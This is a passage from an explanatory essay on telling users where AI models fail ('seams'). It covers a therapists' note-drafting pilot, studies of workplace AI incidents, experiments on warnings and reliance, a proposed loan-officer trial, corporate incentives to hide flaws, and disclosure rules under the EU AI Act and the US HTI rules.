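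Many therapists responded by writing a second, more polished set of notes just for the tool. One realised while typing up her scribbles that "I may as well just type it into SOAP format". Another stopped using the tool for roughly half to three quarters of her notes because she didn't have the energy to correct its drafts. Therapists whose habits already suited the tools adapted more easily.

The drafts also contained errors that matter in a legal record. One therapist found that "anxious" had become "has anxiety", which she was not allowed to write. Another found that things she had been told were recorded as her own observations, and both models dropped recommendations she had listed. A third found family updates under "plan" instead of "subjective".

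A notice about these errors could have helped. On an invented Reflection Card, it might read:

We expected your notes to show who saw what. If they don't, the draft may present a parent's report as your own observation, so every sentence that begins "I observed" needs checking. We also expected a detailed scratch note for every visit. If you have only a few words, it's better to write the SOAP note yourself.

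The first entry would have told therapists where to look for a serious error, but checking takes time, and the tool was meant to save time. The second would have been especially useful in schools, where therapists had to find out for themselves that the tool didn't suit their visits. But several therapists had already decided that the tool was inappropriate in some situations and felt pressured to use it anyway. To help them, the card would have had to say explicitly that the centre allowed them to ignore the tool.

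The pilot's most important assumption was that SOAP notes were what took up therapists' time, and no card could have corrected it. One therapist said the problem was "the amount of things we have to do". Another pointed out that a pre-assessment form, a SOAP note and a consent form all documented the same interaction. The centre had also recently moved to a new records system that required repetitive clicking. The tools left the duplicate forms in place, and removing them would probably have helped more than a better model. Some therapists also valued the notes and wanted to keep writing them, which was the work the tools had automated. One therapist saw around 60 families and relied on her notes to remember what she had done with each.

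The therapists knew all of this before the pilot began. A team that had asked them to fill in the "reality" column of a seam whiteboard could have learned that many visits produced no usable scratch note. The case is therefore stronger evidence for looking for seams with users before release than for showing seams on a screen. This conclusion benefits from hindsight, though, because the interviewers asked about the habits that turned out to matter.

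The evidence comes from one centre, whose administrators recruited the participants. Kupferschmidt and colleagues did not measure how long notes took, so the therapists' reports that the tools saved no time are impressions. Everyone used Copilot first, so fatigue may have made them less patient with the custom model.

Llama 3 8B was small even when the centre chose it, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes with headings or with words like "anxious". But it still couldn't recover details that nobody recorded. Ambient scribes, which draft a note from the audio of a visit, avoid the need for scratch notes. Kupferschmidt and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute that counted about 60 of them in use in the United States. The report found benefits for burnout and mental effort but mixed feedback on time saved. Recording would also be much harder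 to arrange in a classroom, where other children are present, than in a private appointment.

### What incident reports can show

The Thai nurses retook photographs and the Canadian therapists rewrote notes to make up for what the AI couldn't do. Sarah Fox and colleagues call this kind of extra labour "patchwork". In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious consequences of a poor fit between AI systems and the people who work with them.

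The researchers collected 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public archive based mostly on news reports, covering 2013 to 2025. GPT-5, a language model, identified 286 of these as workplace incidents. They kept the 214 that involved at least one task from a list of 171, such as gathering legal research or analysing employment data. Because an incident can involve several tasks, this gave 482 pairs of a task and an incident.

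For the tasks on the list, 202 workers and 197 software developers had rated what an AI system should be like, using 12 pairs of opposite traits. One pair was imaginative and practical, and another was fast and explainable. For each task in each incident, GPT-5 read the news reports and answered two questions:

1. Did the system show the opposite of the trait that workers preferred?
2. Would the incident still have happened if the system had shown the preferred trait?

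If the first answer was yes and the second was no, the researchers counted the mismatch as a cause. They found at least one such mismatch in 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%). The 72 workplace incidents without a matching task might have been different, but even if none involved a mismatch, the share would still be 179 of 286, or 63%.

These large shares don't mean that most workplace incidents come from seams. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the task combinations where the researchers found one, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted "precise". Almost any wrong answer is imprecise, and few workers would ask for imprecision, so this category probably includes many ordinary errors. The study also didn't compare these systems with workplace systems that caused no incident, and 83.6% would be unremarkable if four fifths of those also differed from what workers prefer.

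The second question is particularly hard to answer from a news report, which may not explain how a system worked, let alone what would have happened with a different one. Two researchers reviewed GPT-5's judgments on 100 incidents and largely agreed with them. Their agreement suggests that the model read the reports sensibly, but it can't establish what caused the incidents. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prove causation as a controlled experiment would, and that their sources over-represent newsworthy incidents and incidents in the United States.

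The researchers also estimated how often design was responsible. They attributed a mismatch to developers if the surveyed developers favoured the trait that workers didn't want. They put this share at 73.6%, although their counts, 293 of 378 task combinations, give 77.5%. The developers were engineers in the United States who answered a survey, and they had not necessarily built any of the systems involved. The result shows that developers' preferences often conflict with workers', which makes design a plausible source of trouble, but the researchers did not trace individual incidents to actual design decisions.

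Incidents with systems that were too fast and not explainable enough became less common over time, while incidents with systems that were too imaginative increased after 2022, as generative AI spread. In the legal sector, where 97% of incidents involved a mismatch, the usual problem was invented references.

### When could a notice have prevented an incident?

A South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius, which had supposedly been trained on South African precedents. While working on an urgent court filing, the team discovered that the tool had produced case law that did not exist. Here a notice such as "This tool can invent cases, so look up every citation before you file" could plausibly have led to a better action, because it describes a specific check that a lawyer has the means and authority to carry out. The team might still have skipped the check under time pressure.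 The notice would also be a stopgap, since a tool that checked its own citations against a legal database would be better.

Amazon's system for managing Flex delivery drivers decided which drivers to fire largely from measures such as punctuality, and penalised some for delays caused by traffic, weather or difficult routes. If its builders assumed that a late driver was a bad driver, the drivers could have corrected them. But people rarely reviewed the decisions, so there was often nobody to read a notice about a wrong assumption and act on it. Ehsan and colleagues limit their proposal to AI that supports human decisions, not full automation, and this case shows why the limit matters. Amazon needed to give a person the time and power to review each dismissal, or stop using the system for dismissals.

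It's also doubtful that the fault was a seam. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues quote an engineer who said people inside Amazon thought the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". If managers knew the system treated some drivers unfairly and accepted it, a design exercise would have had no mistaken assumption to uncover.

In another incident, an AI system that made decisions about sending technical workers into the field kept raising false alarms. The staff knew some cases needed human judgment, but "the automation team was unable to turn off the bot". The staff needed a way to overrule the system, since a warning on the screen would only have repeated what they already knew.

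## Do people decide better when told where a model fails?

A lawyer who reads that a research tool can invent cases may look up every citation, skim the warning and carry on, or abandon a tool that is usually right. Seamful XAI depends on most users checking the output. The 43-person study didn't measure decisions, so it couldn't show whether they do. Future studies should test whether telling users about a seam reduces over-reliance without an equal rise in under-reliance.

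### Counting both kinds of mistake

In a hypothetical trial, loan officers see 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the correct decision. One group sees no notice, a second reads that the software is sometimes wrong, and a third reads about a specific seam.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong, accepted (over-reliance) | Wrong, rejected | Correct decisions |
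|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 72 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 77 |
| General warning | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Seam notice | 67 | 13 | 3 | 17 | 84 |

Officers accept 87 recommendations without a notice and 70 with either kind of notice. A study that counted only acceptances, or asked officers how much they trusted the software, could therefore find the two notices equally effective. But compared with no notice, officers make seven fewer correct decisions with the general warning and seven more with the seam notice.

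Comparing the two error rates can also mislead. With the general warning, over-reliance falls from 75% to 50% of wrong recommendations, and under-reliance rises from 10% to 25% of right ones. The fall of 25 points looks larger than the rise of 15, yet the officers do worse because right recommendations are four times as common. If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

change in correct decisions = w × (fall in over-reliance) − (1 − w) × (rise in under-reliance).

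If a model is right 80% of the time, and a warning cuts over-reliance by 25 points but raises under-reliance by 15, accuracy changes by 0.2 × 25 − 0.8 × 15 = −7 points. For accuracy to improve with this model, over-reliance must fall by more than four points for every point that under-reliance rises. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it must fall by more than 19. Warnings about a good model must therefore be much more precise than warnings about a poor one. A bank would also weigh the two mistakes by their cost, since approving a bad loan and turning away a good customer are not equally expensive.

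### Do people notice the problem on their own?

*You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift, when cases differ from its training data. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people relied on the model more for these cases, even though it was less accurate on them. This suggests that warnings are needed, because people may not become more careful with such cases on their own.

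Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found that people's reactions depend on the task. In two of their tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or violate the terms of pretrial release. The researchers trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, then added younger ones to the test. In another task, participants guessed a person's profession from a short biography, using a model trained on longer ones. For each task, 1,296 people recruited online judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The six conditions ranged from no AI help to interactive explanations that let participants change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change. Participants were not told about the mismatch in any condition.

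Participants judging defendants agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases, including cases where it was wrong. When they judged biographies, they generally agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases, as in Chiang and Yin's study. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful but did not improve decisions. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who used the interactive explanations were more likely to focus on age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

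These experiments show how people behave without a seam notice. A notice could have said, "We trained this model on nobody under 25." Participants could have applied it easily, since every profile gave the defendant's age, but in one of the two datasets it would probably have helped little. The model was right about 55.0% of the younger defendants, and people without AI help were right about 55.9%, in a test where guessing would score 50%. Participants who learned to distrust the model would have had nothing better to rely on. Nadia is much better placed because she can look up the current limit.

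People often rely too little on a model even without a warning. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions and put in less effort when the AI was confident. In such a setting, a warning that lowers trust in all the AI's predictions would make people respond to them even less, although it might lead people to put in more effort.

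### Warnings about a class of cases

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short warnings about groups of cases where a model does badly. They recruited 225 people online and assigned each to one of three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with warnings.

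The researchers scripted the AI's answers. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right, but only three of the other ten, which came from two groups of five where it was weak, such as two similar woodpeckers. On each of those ten, participants in the warning condition were told the model's accuracy for that type of item, for example 20%.

People with the AI and warnings outscored people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and about 8 on birds (0 to 16). The two groups did not differ significantly on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. These comparisons combine the effect of the warnings with the effect of having an AI at all. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task between the two groups that had the AI, which differed only in whether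 they received warnings. The abstract's statement that such descriptions can "significantly improve" decisions is therefore easy to misread. With 25 people per group, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

The warnings clearly helped with the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the warning removed that harm. Participants could evidently tell the two species apart by looking, so they needed only a reason not to defer to the AI.

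The warnings made no significant difference on the flagged reviews. This is surprising because each review was either real or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer on all ten flagged reviews would have got seven right. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Few people seem to have worked out that a figure such as "20% accurate" meant they should reverse the AI's answer. This supports the co-design study's suggestion that each seam should come with a recommended action.

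Like a Reflection Card, these warnings named a specific weakness, and the software placed them on exactly the right items. But they described only how often the model failed, while a seam notice would also give the mistaken assumption, which might help a user see what to do. A moderate benefit could also take time to appear, since the accuracy of people who saw warnings rose by about 0.6 points with each successive review and 0.3 points with each successive bird.

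### Lessons before use

Another experiment taught people about an AI's weaknesses before they began work. Software looked for groups of cases where the AI or people did better, and a language model wrote a description of each group. In each lesson, a participant judged an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the group's description with advice to rely on the AI or ignore it.

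In the main task, about 50 people in each condition decided whether a blurred street photograph contained a traffic light. Everyone with AI help first read a general description of the model, including its performance on some subgroups.

| Help given | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI and advice on each relevant case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
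| AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Only the 5.4-point gain from lessons on photographs was a statistically significant difference from the AI-only condition after correction for multiple comparisons. Advice on the individual case added no clear benefit and seems to have slowed people down. People who received it without lessons took about six seconds longer per exam question.

The AI for the exam questions was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and it was right about 73% of the time, compared with 53% for unaided people. As with the younger defendants, a person who doubted it often had no better answer. Some of the advice was also hard to interpret. One message told people to ignore the AI because it was often wrong on various questions about algebra, biology, public relations and statistics. That may accurately describe a cluster in the data, but it doesn't describe a weakness a person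 could recognise. A team that tried to write it as a seam, with an expectation and a reality that differs from it, would probably have noticed that it could state neither.

### Writing the limits into the system

In the experiment by Lai and colleagues on moderating social media comments, 240 online workers decided in advance where a model was trustworthy, and software enforced their decisions. Each worker searched a set of comments for a keyword and looked at how the model handled the results. If the model seemed reliable on those comments, the worker could make the keyword a rule. The finished system flagged a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model classified it as toxic.

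The main measure was precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. The workers' rules raised the model's precision, whether it had been trained on comments from the same source or from elsewhere. With training data from the same source, the model and the workers' rules together did better than the model alone or keyword rules alone. With training data from elsewhere, keyword rules without the model did better than the combination.

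Low precision matters to the people who handle the flags. When Lai and colleagues deployed a version of their model on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

This arrangement is only distantly related to a seam notice, since nobody reads a warning about an individual comment. Where it's feasible, it may be better than a notice. Nadia's bank could automatically send every rejected applicant with four or five active loans to manual underwriting, and no officer would have to remember why. But everything outside the rules needs another solution. Forum moderators can often ignore the remaining comments, but a bank has to decide every application.

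### Warnings on the single case

*Warnings and Endorsements* describes three online experiments in which people adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. Some cases were outliers, with values beyond those in the training data. These needed larger adjustments than ordinary cases, but participants who saw both kinds of case did not vary their adjustments enough. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only ordinary cases or only outliers.

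In the second experiment, a warning on each outlier reduced this distance by an average of 35%. An endorsement on each ordinary case, which told participants that its values were within the usual range, reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%. A rough comparison with the first experiment suggests that, even with these messages, participants would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one type of case. In the third experiment, the messages still worked for cases only slightly outside the training range.

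This is the most encouraging evidence for telling users about a mismatch when they are making a decision. The message was specific to the case and gave the reason for doubt. The measure of success penalised both too much and too little adjustment. The message is a good template for notices about population seams.

But the same system would probably make things worse for Ahmed. His application is not an outlier, so it would trigger no warning, and an endorsement might reassure Nadia that the software was trained on many applications like his. That would be true, but the rule for judging such applications has since changed. A bank that used endorsements would have to switch them off for any group affected by a known seam.

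The confidence score that Park and colleagues showed to users of health software has the same weakness. They calculated it from how unusual an input was, so a photograph unlike the training images received a low score. In their user study, the score helped participants base medical decisions only on high-scoring results. Participants also said they were more willing to make such decisions when they could see the score.

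Trusting a high confidence score is right if the score is reliable. But if the score stays high when the model misjudges an unfamiliar image, people who have learned to trust high scores could be more confident in the wrong diagnosis than people who have never seen a score. The score also comes without a reason, so users can't use their own knowledge to question it.

### Telling people what the model cannot see

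In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested notices about information a model lacks. They asked 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of houses from eight facts about each one. A model also predicted each price, but the researchers withheld three of the facts from it: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of materials and finish.

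Participants first practised on 12 houses and saw the true price after each. They then predicted prices for another 12 without feedback. One group was not told which three facts the model lacked, a second read this once at the start, and a third also saw a reminder on every house with those facts highlighted.

In all three groups, people's predictions were closer to the true price than the model's:

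| Notice | Average improvement on the model's error |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and on every house | $20,226 |

Neither notice improved accuracy significantly over no notice, but the repeated reminder changed how people reached their predictions. Participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale combined the model's price with the missing facts more consistently. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish, the most useful of the missing facts.

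The single notice made less experienced participants' predictions less accurate. Knowing that the model was missing something changed their predictions, but they didn't make better use of the missing facts. The reminders appeared to prevent this harm. A briefing on the first day without later reminders may therefore be worse for a junior officer like Marco than no briefing.

A notice can also draw attention to facts that don't matter. Type of heating added little to the information the model already used, and ten of the 12 practice houses had the same type. Less experienced participants who had read a notice still tried to use heating type during practice, until feedback showed them that it didn't help. Loan officers rarely get such feedback, so they might keep adjusting for an irrelevant seam for years.

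Of these experiments, this one is closest in content to a seam notice, because Holstein and colleagues described a real gap in the model's information that users could fill from what was in front of them. The notice did not improve accuracy, which is a serious result for Seamful XAI, but the conditions left little room for improvement. Participants had only eight facts to read and got immediate feedback during practice, and even people without a notice learned to use the bathrooms and the finish rating. A notice would help more in a hospital record with hundreds of entries, or where the missing information is easy to overlook.

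### How warnings lose their effect

People who keep seeing the same message may begin to ignore it, a problem called alert fatigue. The number of notices a bank displays depends heavily on how precisely it can target them. In the earlier invented batch of 1,000 applications, the software rejected 250, including 50 because of the outdated limit. Suppose 60 of the rejected applicants had four or five active loans, and ten of those 60 would have been rejected for other reasons anyway.

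| Notice | Times shown | Rejections caused by the old limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This software can be wrong", on every application | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| The outdated limit, on every rejection | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| The outdated limit, on rejections with four or five loans | 60 | 50 | 83% |

An officer who reads the first notice will find it irrelevant 19 times out of 20 and learn to click past it. The second requires a quick look at the number of loans, which an officer can easily skip late in the week. The third is nearly always relevant. But software that can identify the affected applicants could often apply the correct limit too, so the most precise notices are possible mainly where the error could also be fixed. They are still useful if a supplier controls the model and the bank controls only the screen, or if a corrected model is waiting for approval.

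None of these experiments tested alert fatigue properly. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, a third of the items had a warning, and seven out of ten warnings were on items the AI had got wrong. The researchers kept their warnings few and short because of earlier findings on fatigue and information overload. The task lasted about 15 minutes, whereas an officer in a real office might see a notice every day for a year.

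Experts may tire of warnings even sooner, because they already know much of what the warnings contain. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) notes that emergency clinicians often complain about predictive tools that highlight irrelevant patients or ones they are already watching. The researchers studied how intensive-care clinicians used eight kinds of AI information about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They interviewed and observed six care teams, and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding difficult cases.

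Some information helped physicians resolve a contradiction in a patient's data, and some led a physician to consider an alternative treatment or favour a particular plan. Clinicians valued information that added to what they already knew, suited their current goals and supported the right part of the decision. The information included unusual features of a case, which is similar to an outlier warning but describes the patient, not a fault in the model. The study gives good reason to expect experts to ignore a seam they already know about. It doesn't show whether warnings reduce errors, which would be difficult to test in sepsis because clinicians often can't know at the time which treatment is best.

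Another risk is that people come to distrust all of a model's outputs. One experienced participant in the house-price study, who had read the notice once, wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all, especially since they were missing information". Yet the model's price was a useful starting point, and other participants did well by adjusting it up or down. General warnings seem especially likely to cause blanket distrust because they give no reason to doubt one output more than another. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust depends on both the accuracy they are told and the accuracy they observe. Hearing that a model is 80% accurate, for example, may correctly lower someone's overall trust, but it can't help them pick out the wrong 20%. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, by contrast,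 warnings about specific groups made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, found it helpful or wanted to use it again.

Users may also be unable to tell whether a warning applies. Loan officers can count active loans, and a birdwatcher can recognise a woodpecker, but "Trained on North American patients" is much harder to apply, because a given patient may or may not differ from those patients in a way that matters. Holstein and colleagues' result suggests that inexperienced users may respond to such uncertainty by adjusting anyway. The team that writes a Reflection Card could easily check for this by giving several users the same 20 cases, asking which ones the notice applies to, and revising the notice if they disagree.

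### A trial of seam notices

A direct test could use the loan example. The participants should be working loan officers, because online volunteers would not know the rules or feel the pressure to follow the software. The applications should be simulated, because it would be wrong for a bank that knew about the outdated limit to keep applying it to real customers for an experiment. If the researchers write the lending rules in advance, they can still know the correct decision on each application.

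Officers would be randomly assigned to one of five versions of the same screen, all with the same feature attributions:

- no notice
- a general warning that the software can be wrong
- a reminder that the limit has been five since 2021, with no mention of the software
- a Reflection Card which adds that the software still applies the old limit of three
- the same card, shown only on affected applications

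If officers do equally well with the reminder, they needed only a bulletin about the regulation, and information about the software's assumptions added nothing. None of the experiments above separates the effect of a reminder from the effect of information about a model's assumptions.

The mix of applications matters as much as the notices. It should include cases on which a careless reader of the card would go wrong:

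| Application | Software | Correct decision | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with four loans | Reject | Approve | Whether the card reduces over-reliance |
| Four loans and a very poor repayment record | Reject | Reject | Whether officers approve everyone the card mentions |
| Two loans and too little income | Reject | Reject | Whether distrust spreads to unrelated cases |
| Two loans, with monthly income entered as annual | Reject | Approve | Whether a card about one seam distracts from others |

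The researchers should announce in advance how they will measure over-reliance, under-reliance, correct decisions and time per application. They would need more officers to rule out a rise in under-reliance than to detect a fall in over-reliance. Suppose that a 15-percentage-point fall in over-reliance would be worthwhile, and that officers' individual rates have a standard deviation of 30 points. About 63 officers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If rates of under-reliance have a standard deviation of 15 points and there is no real change, the researchers would need about 142 officers per version, or 710 in all, for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than 5 points. These standard deviations are guesses, which a small pilot could replace. If the researchers cannot recruit 710 officers, they could drop the general warning and the targeted card and keep the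 other three versions, which would require 426.

A single session can't test alert fatigue, so some officers should continue for a month with a few applications a day, only one in 20 of which involves the outdated limit. At the end of the month, the researchers should correct the limit in the software and remove the card. Officers who had learned to overrule rejections of people with four or five loans would then need to stop, because those rejections would now be right. Any who continued would be relying on an outdated assumption they had learned from the card.

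## Who decides which seams users see?

Choosing which seams to show also means choosing which to hide. Participants in the co-design study left 38 of their 85 seams off the Reflection Card, and one said that "the seams revealed are just as intentional as the ones hidden". Nobody in that study had anything to gain from hiding a seam, because the lending software was imaginary and no one was trying to sell it, but a real supplier might have a lot to gain.

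Ehsan and colleagues ask the team to justify the seams it shows but not the ones it hides. For long lists, they suggest ranking seams by how well they fit business goals. A supplier that did this could, in good faith, rank its most embarrassing seam last and leave it off the card. The card would still look complete to Nadia, because nothing on it shows that a seam was left out.

A supplier could also mislead users deliberately with a partial list, naming three harmless seams to look candid and leaving out the one that matters. Ehsan and Riedl distinguish the unintended bad effects of explanations from dark patterns, which are designs that trick users on purpose, and note that a designer can turn such effects into dark patterns. None of the experiments on warnings tested whether a partial list makes people trust a system too much.

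### When a seam is bad for business

Participants expected this conflict. One asked "who wins out?" when a product team's plan for selling the software clashes with the aims of the AI ethics team. They suggested that teams agree on their goals before they start so they don't fight over the card later.

This would prevent some disputes. If the product team worries that warnings will slow officers down, and the ethics team worries about wrong rejections, they could agree to show a notice only on the rejections it concerns. It is much less likely to work when one team's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the supplier is bidding for a contract with a second bank while its software still applies the old limit on active loans. Even if both teams had sincerely agreed to "help users without undermining confidence in the product", the ethics team would write, "The software wrongly rejects sound applicants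 with four or five loans." The product team would prefer, "Regulatory settings may change over time," which is also true but would not help Nadia.

A better agreement would specify in advance which seams nobody may hide. For example, the team could promise to show every seam it knows causes wrong decisions, if users can recognise and correct it. It could also name someone outside the product team to settle disputes, and record each hidden seam with the reason for hiding it. But such a record would be evidence of what the company knew, so its lawyers may advise against keeping one. A company could also avoid having anything to disclose by never looking for seams.

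### Evidence on incentives

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many suggest that leaders resist such work when it costs money or delays a launch. Revealing a damaging seam could do both, so the product team would probably win many disputes over whether to reveal one.

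The figure of 120 is the number of studies that mention the problem, not the number of companies that have it. The evidence is mostly what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and most of the studies did not focus on generative AI.

The review also found progress. Since 2023, studies have described more dedicated roles, formal policies and routine documentation. For some employees, the quality of documentation now counts towards their performance targets. But practitioners still worry that this work will come to be done only to meet requirements.

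Practitioners say four things could persuade a company to invest more: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and regulation. Customer demand looks especially promising for seams. In two studies, explainability work gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it. If a bank asked every bidder for a list of known seams before signing a contract, bidders would have a commercial reason to write one. Appeals to reputation are riskier because they can encourage a company to look responsible without changing much.

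### Who else could choose?

Users are the best judges of whether a seam would help them, and their priorities may differ from the builders'. Deng and colleagues cite a survey in which the general public cared more about transparency and accountability than AI practitioners did. Yet companies usually involve users late, after finishing the main features, and often only through user researchers. Loan officers who see only a draft card can improve its wording, but they can't ask for a seam they don't know the team left out.

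They therefore need to help write the seams or at least see the full list. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that people can write seams separately and give them to one facilitator, which reduces the pressure to conform. A junior officer could then raise an awkward seam without having to defend it in front of the product team.

The bank has more bargaining power than its officers and knows the local conditions, but it may also want to hide some seams. A notice about the outdated limit would send more applications to manual underwriting, which takes staff time, and might prompt complaints from people the bank had already rejected.

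Outside reviewers have less reason to hide a seam, but they often depend on the company for access and payment. Deng and colleagues point out that company-funded evaluators are not truly independent, because the company controls the terms of their work. Researchers have also proposed algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. These boards are still rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

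Dividing the decision seems better than leaving it to one party. The supplier could tell the bank about every seam it knows of, officers could help choose which ones appear on the screen, and an outside reviewer could check the hidden ones. Nobody has tested this arrangement. Its main weakness is that the supplier could still withhold a seam from the others.

### Where the information comes from

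Much of the information for a Reflection Card may already exist. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a short document to accompany a trained model. It covers the model's intended and unsuitable uses, training and test data, performance for different groups, and known limits. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a similar document for datasets, covering why and how people collected the data, who labelled them, what is missing and who maintains them. Deng and colleagues report that companies now use both documents more widely.

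Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed the Model Facts label in 2020 for clinicians. It fits the essentials on one page, and their example describes a sepsis model. A similar label for the software at Nadia's bank might contain these invented entries:

| Part of the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommends approving or rejecting personal loans |
| Last update | 2020 |
| Training data | This bank's decisions from 2015 to 2019 |
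| Performance | Matched officers' decisions on 91% of test applications; no tests at other banks |
| Directions | Use only after the credit report has arrived |
| Warnings | Do not use for business loans |
| Stop using if | Lending rules change, or officers report repeated errors |

The second and last rows would have given Nadia good reason to check the current limit. The rest of the label would not have helped her with Ahmed's application. The 91% might even have reassured her, although it only measures agreement with decisions made under the old rules.

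These documents mostly record what the builders knew and expected. Local validation, in which an organisation tests a model on its own records, can show how the model performs in the place of use. In a 2021 study at Michigan Medicine, for example, a widely used sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported. As with monitoring, the outcomes counted as correct in these tests have to reflect the current rules.

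The supplier may know only the assumptions built into the model, and the bank may know only the conditions in which it is used, so neither may be able to identify a seam alone. Deng and colleagues describe a similar split in generative AI, where developers of general models may lack data from real use, and the companies that build on those models may know little about how they work.

Even a complete document can easily fail to reach the user. The supplier's engineers write it, the bank's purchasing department reads it before signing, and then someone files it. Nadia may never learn that it exists. If she found it, she would have to work out which of its many entries mattered for Ahmed while he waited.

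### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Two of the Act's articles come close to requiring information about seams.

- **Article 13** requires the supplier to provide clear and complete instructions for use. They must state the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups and describe the input data it needs.
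- **Article 10** requires the supplier to examine its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. As far as the intended purpose requires, the data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the supplier intends the system to be used.

Under Article 10, a supplier that trained credit software on German borrowers and sold it for use in Portugal would have to consider relevant differences between the two countries. But the supplier also defines the software's intended purpose, and could limit it to use in Germany. A Portuguese bank that used the software anyway would then have much less protection.

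The instructions under Article 13 go to the bank, as deployer, and not directly to Nadia. Other articles partly address this. Article 14 requires suppliers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and override their outputs. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles specifically requires a notice on the screen when someone makes a decision.

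These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that their start date has moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The duties generally cover systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, so a bank could keep using old software without ever receiving these instructions.

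### The American rule and its withdrawal

A US federal rule went further towards informing users, but only in healthcare. It covered predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that developers supplied as part of certified health-record software. HHS (2023), the federal health department, said the rule would let clinical users assess whether the algorithms they used were fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

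From January 2025, the software had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

The rule did not guarantee that a doctor would see any of this while treating a patient. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that developers could provide the descriptions "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a link to another page was enough. According to Healthcare Dive, developers had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", which did not have to include everyone who received an alert.

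The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS responsible for the rule, has withdrawn these requirements. It proposed the change in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that HTI-5 takes effect on December 28, 2026. The rule removes the duties to support the source attributes, let users access and modify them, and manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC kept this cut but abandoned many of the others it had proposed.

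The proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. For the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible because few doctors would open a separate page of 31 items during an appointment. But the developers had an interest in ending the requirement, and doctors who don't open a separate page might still read one relevant fact beside an alert.

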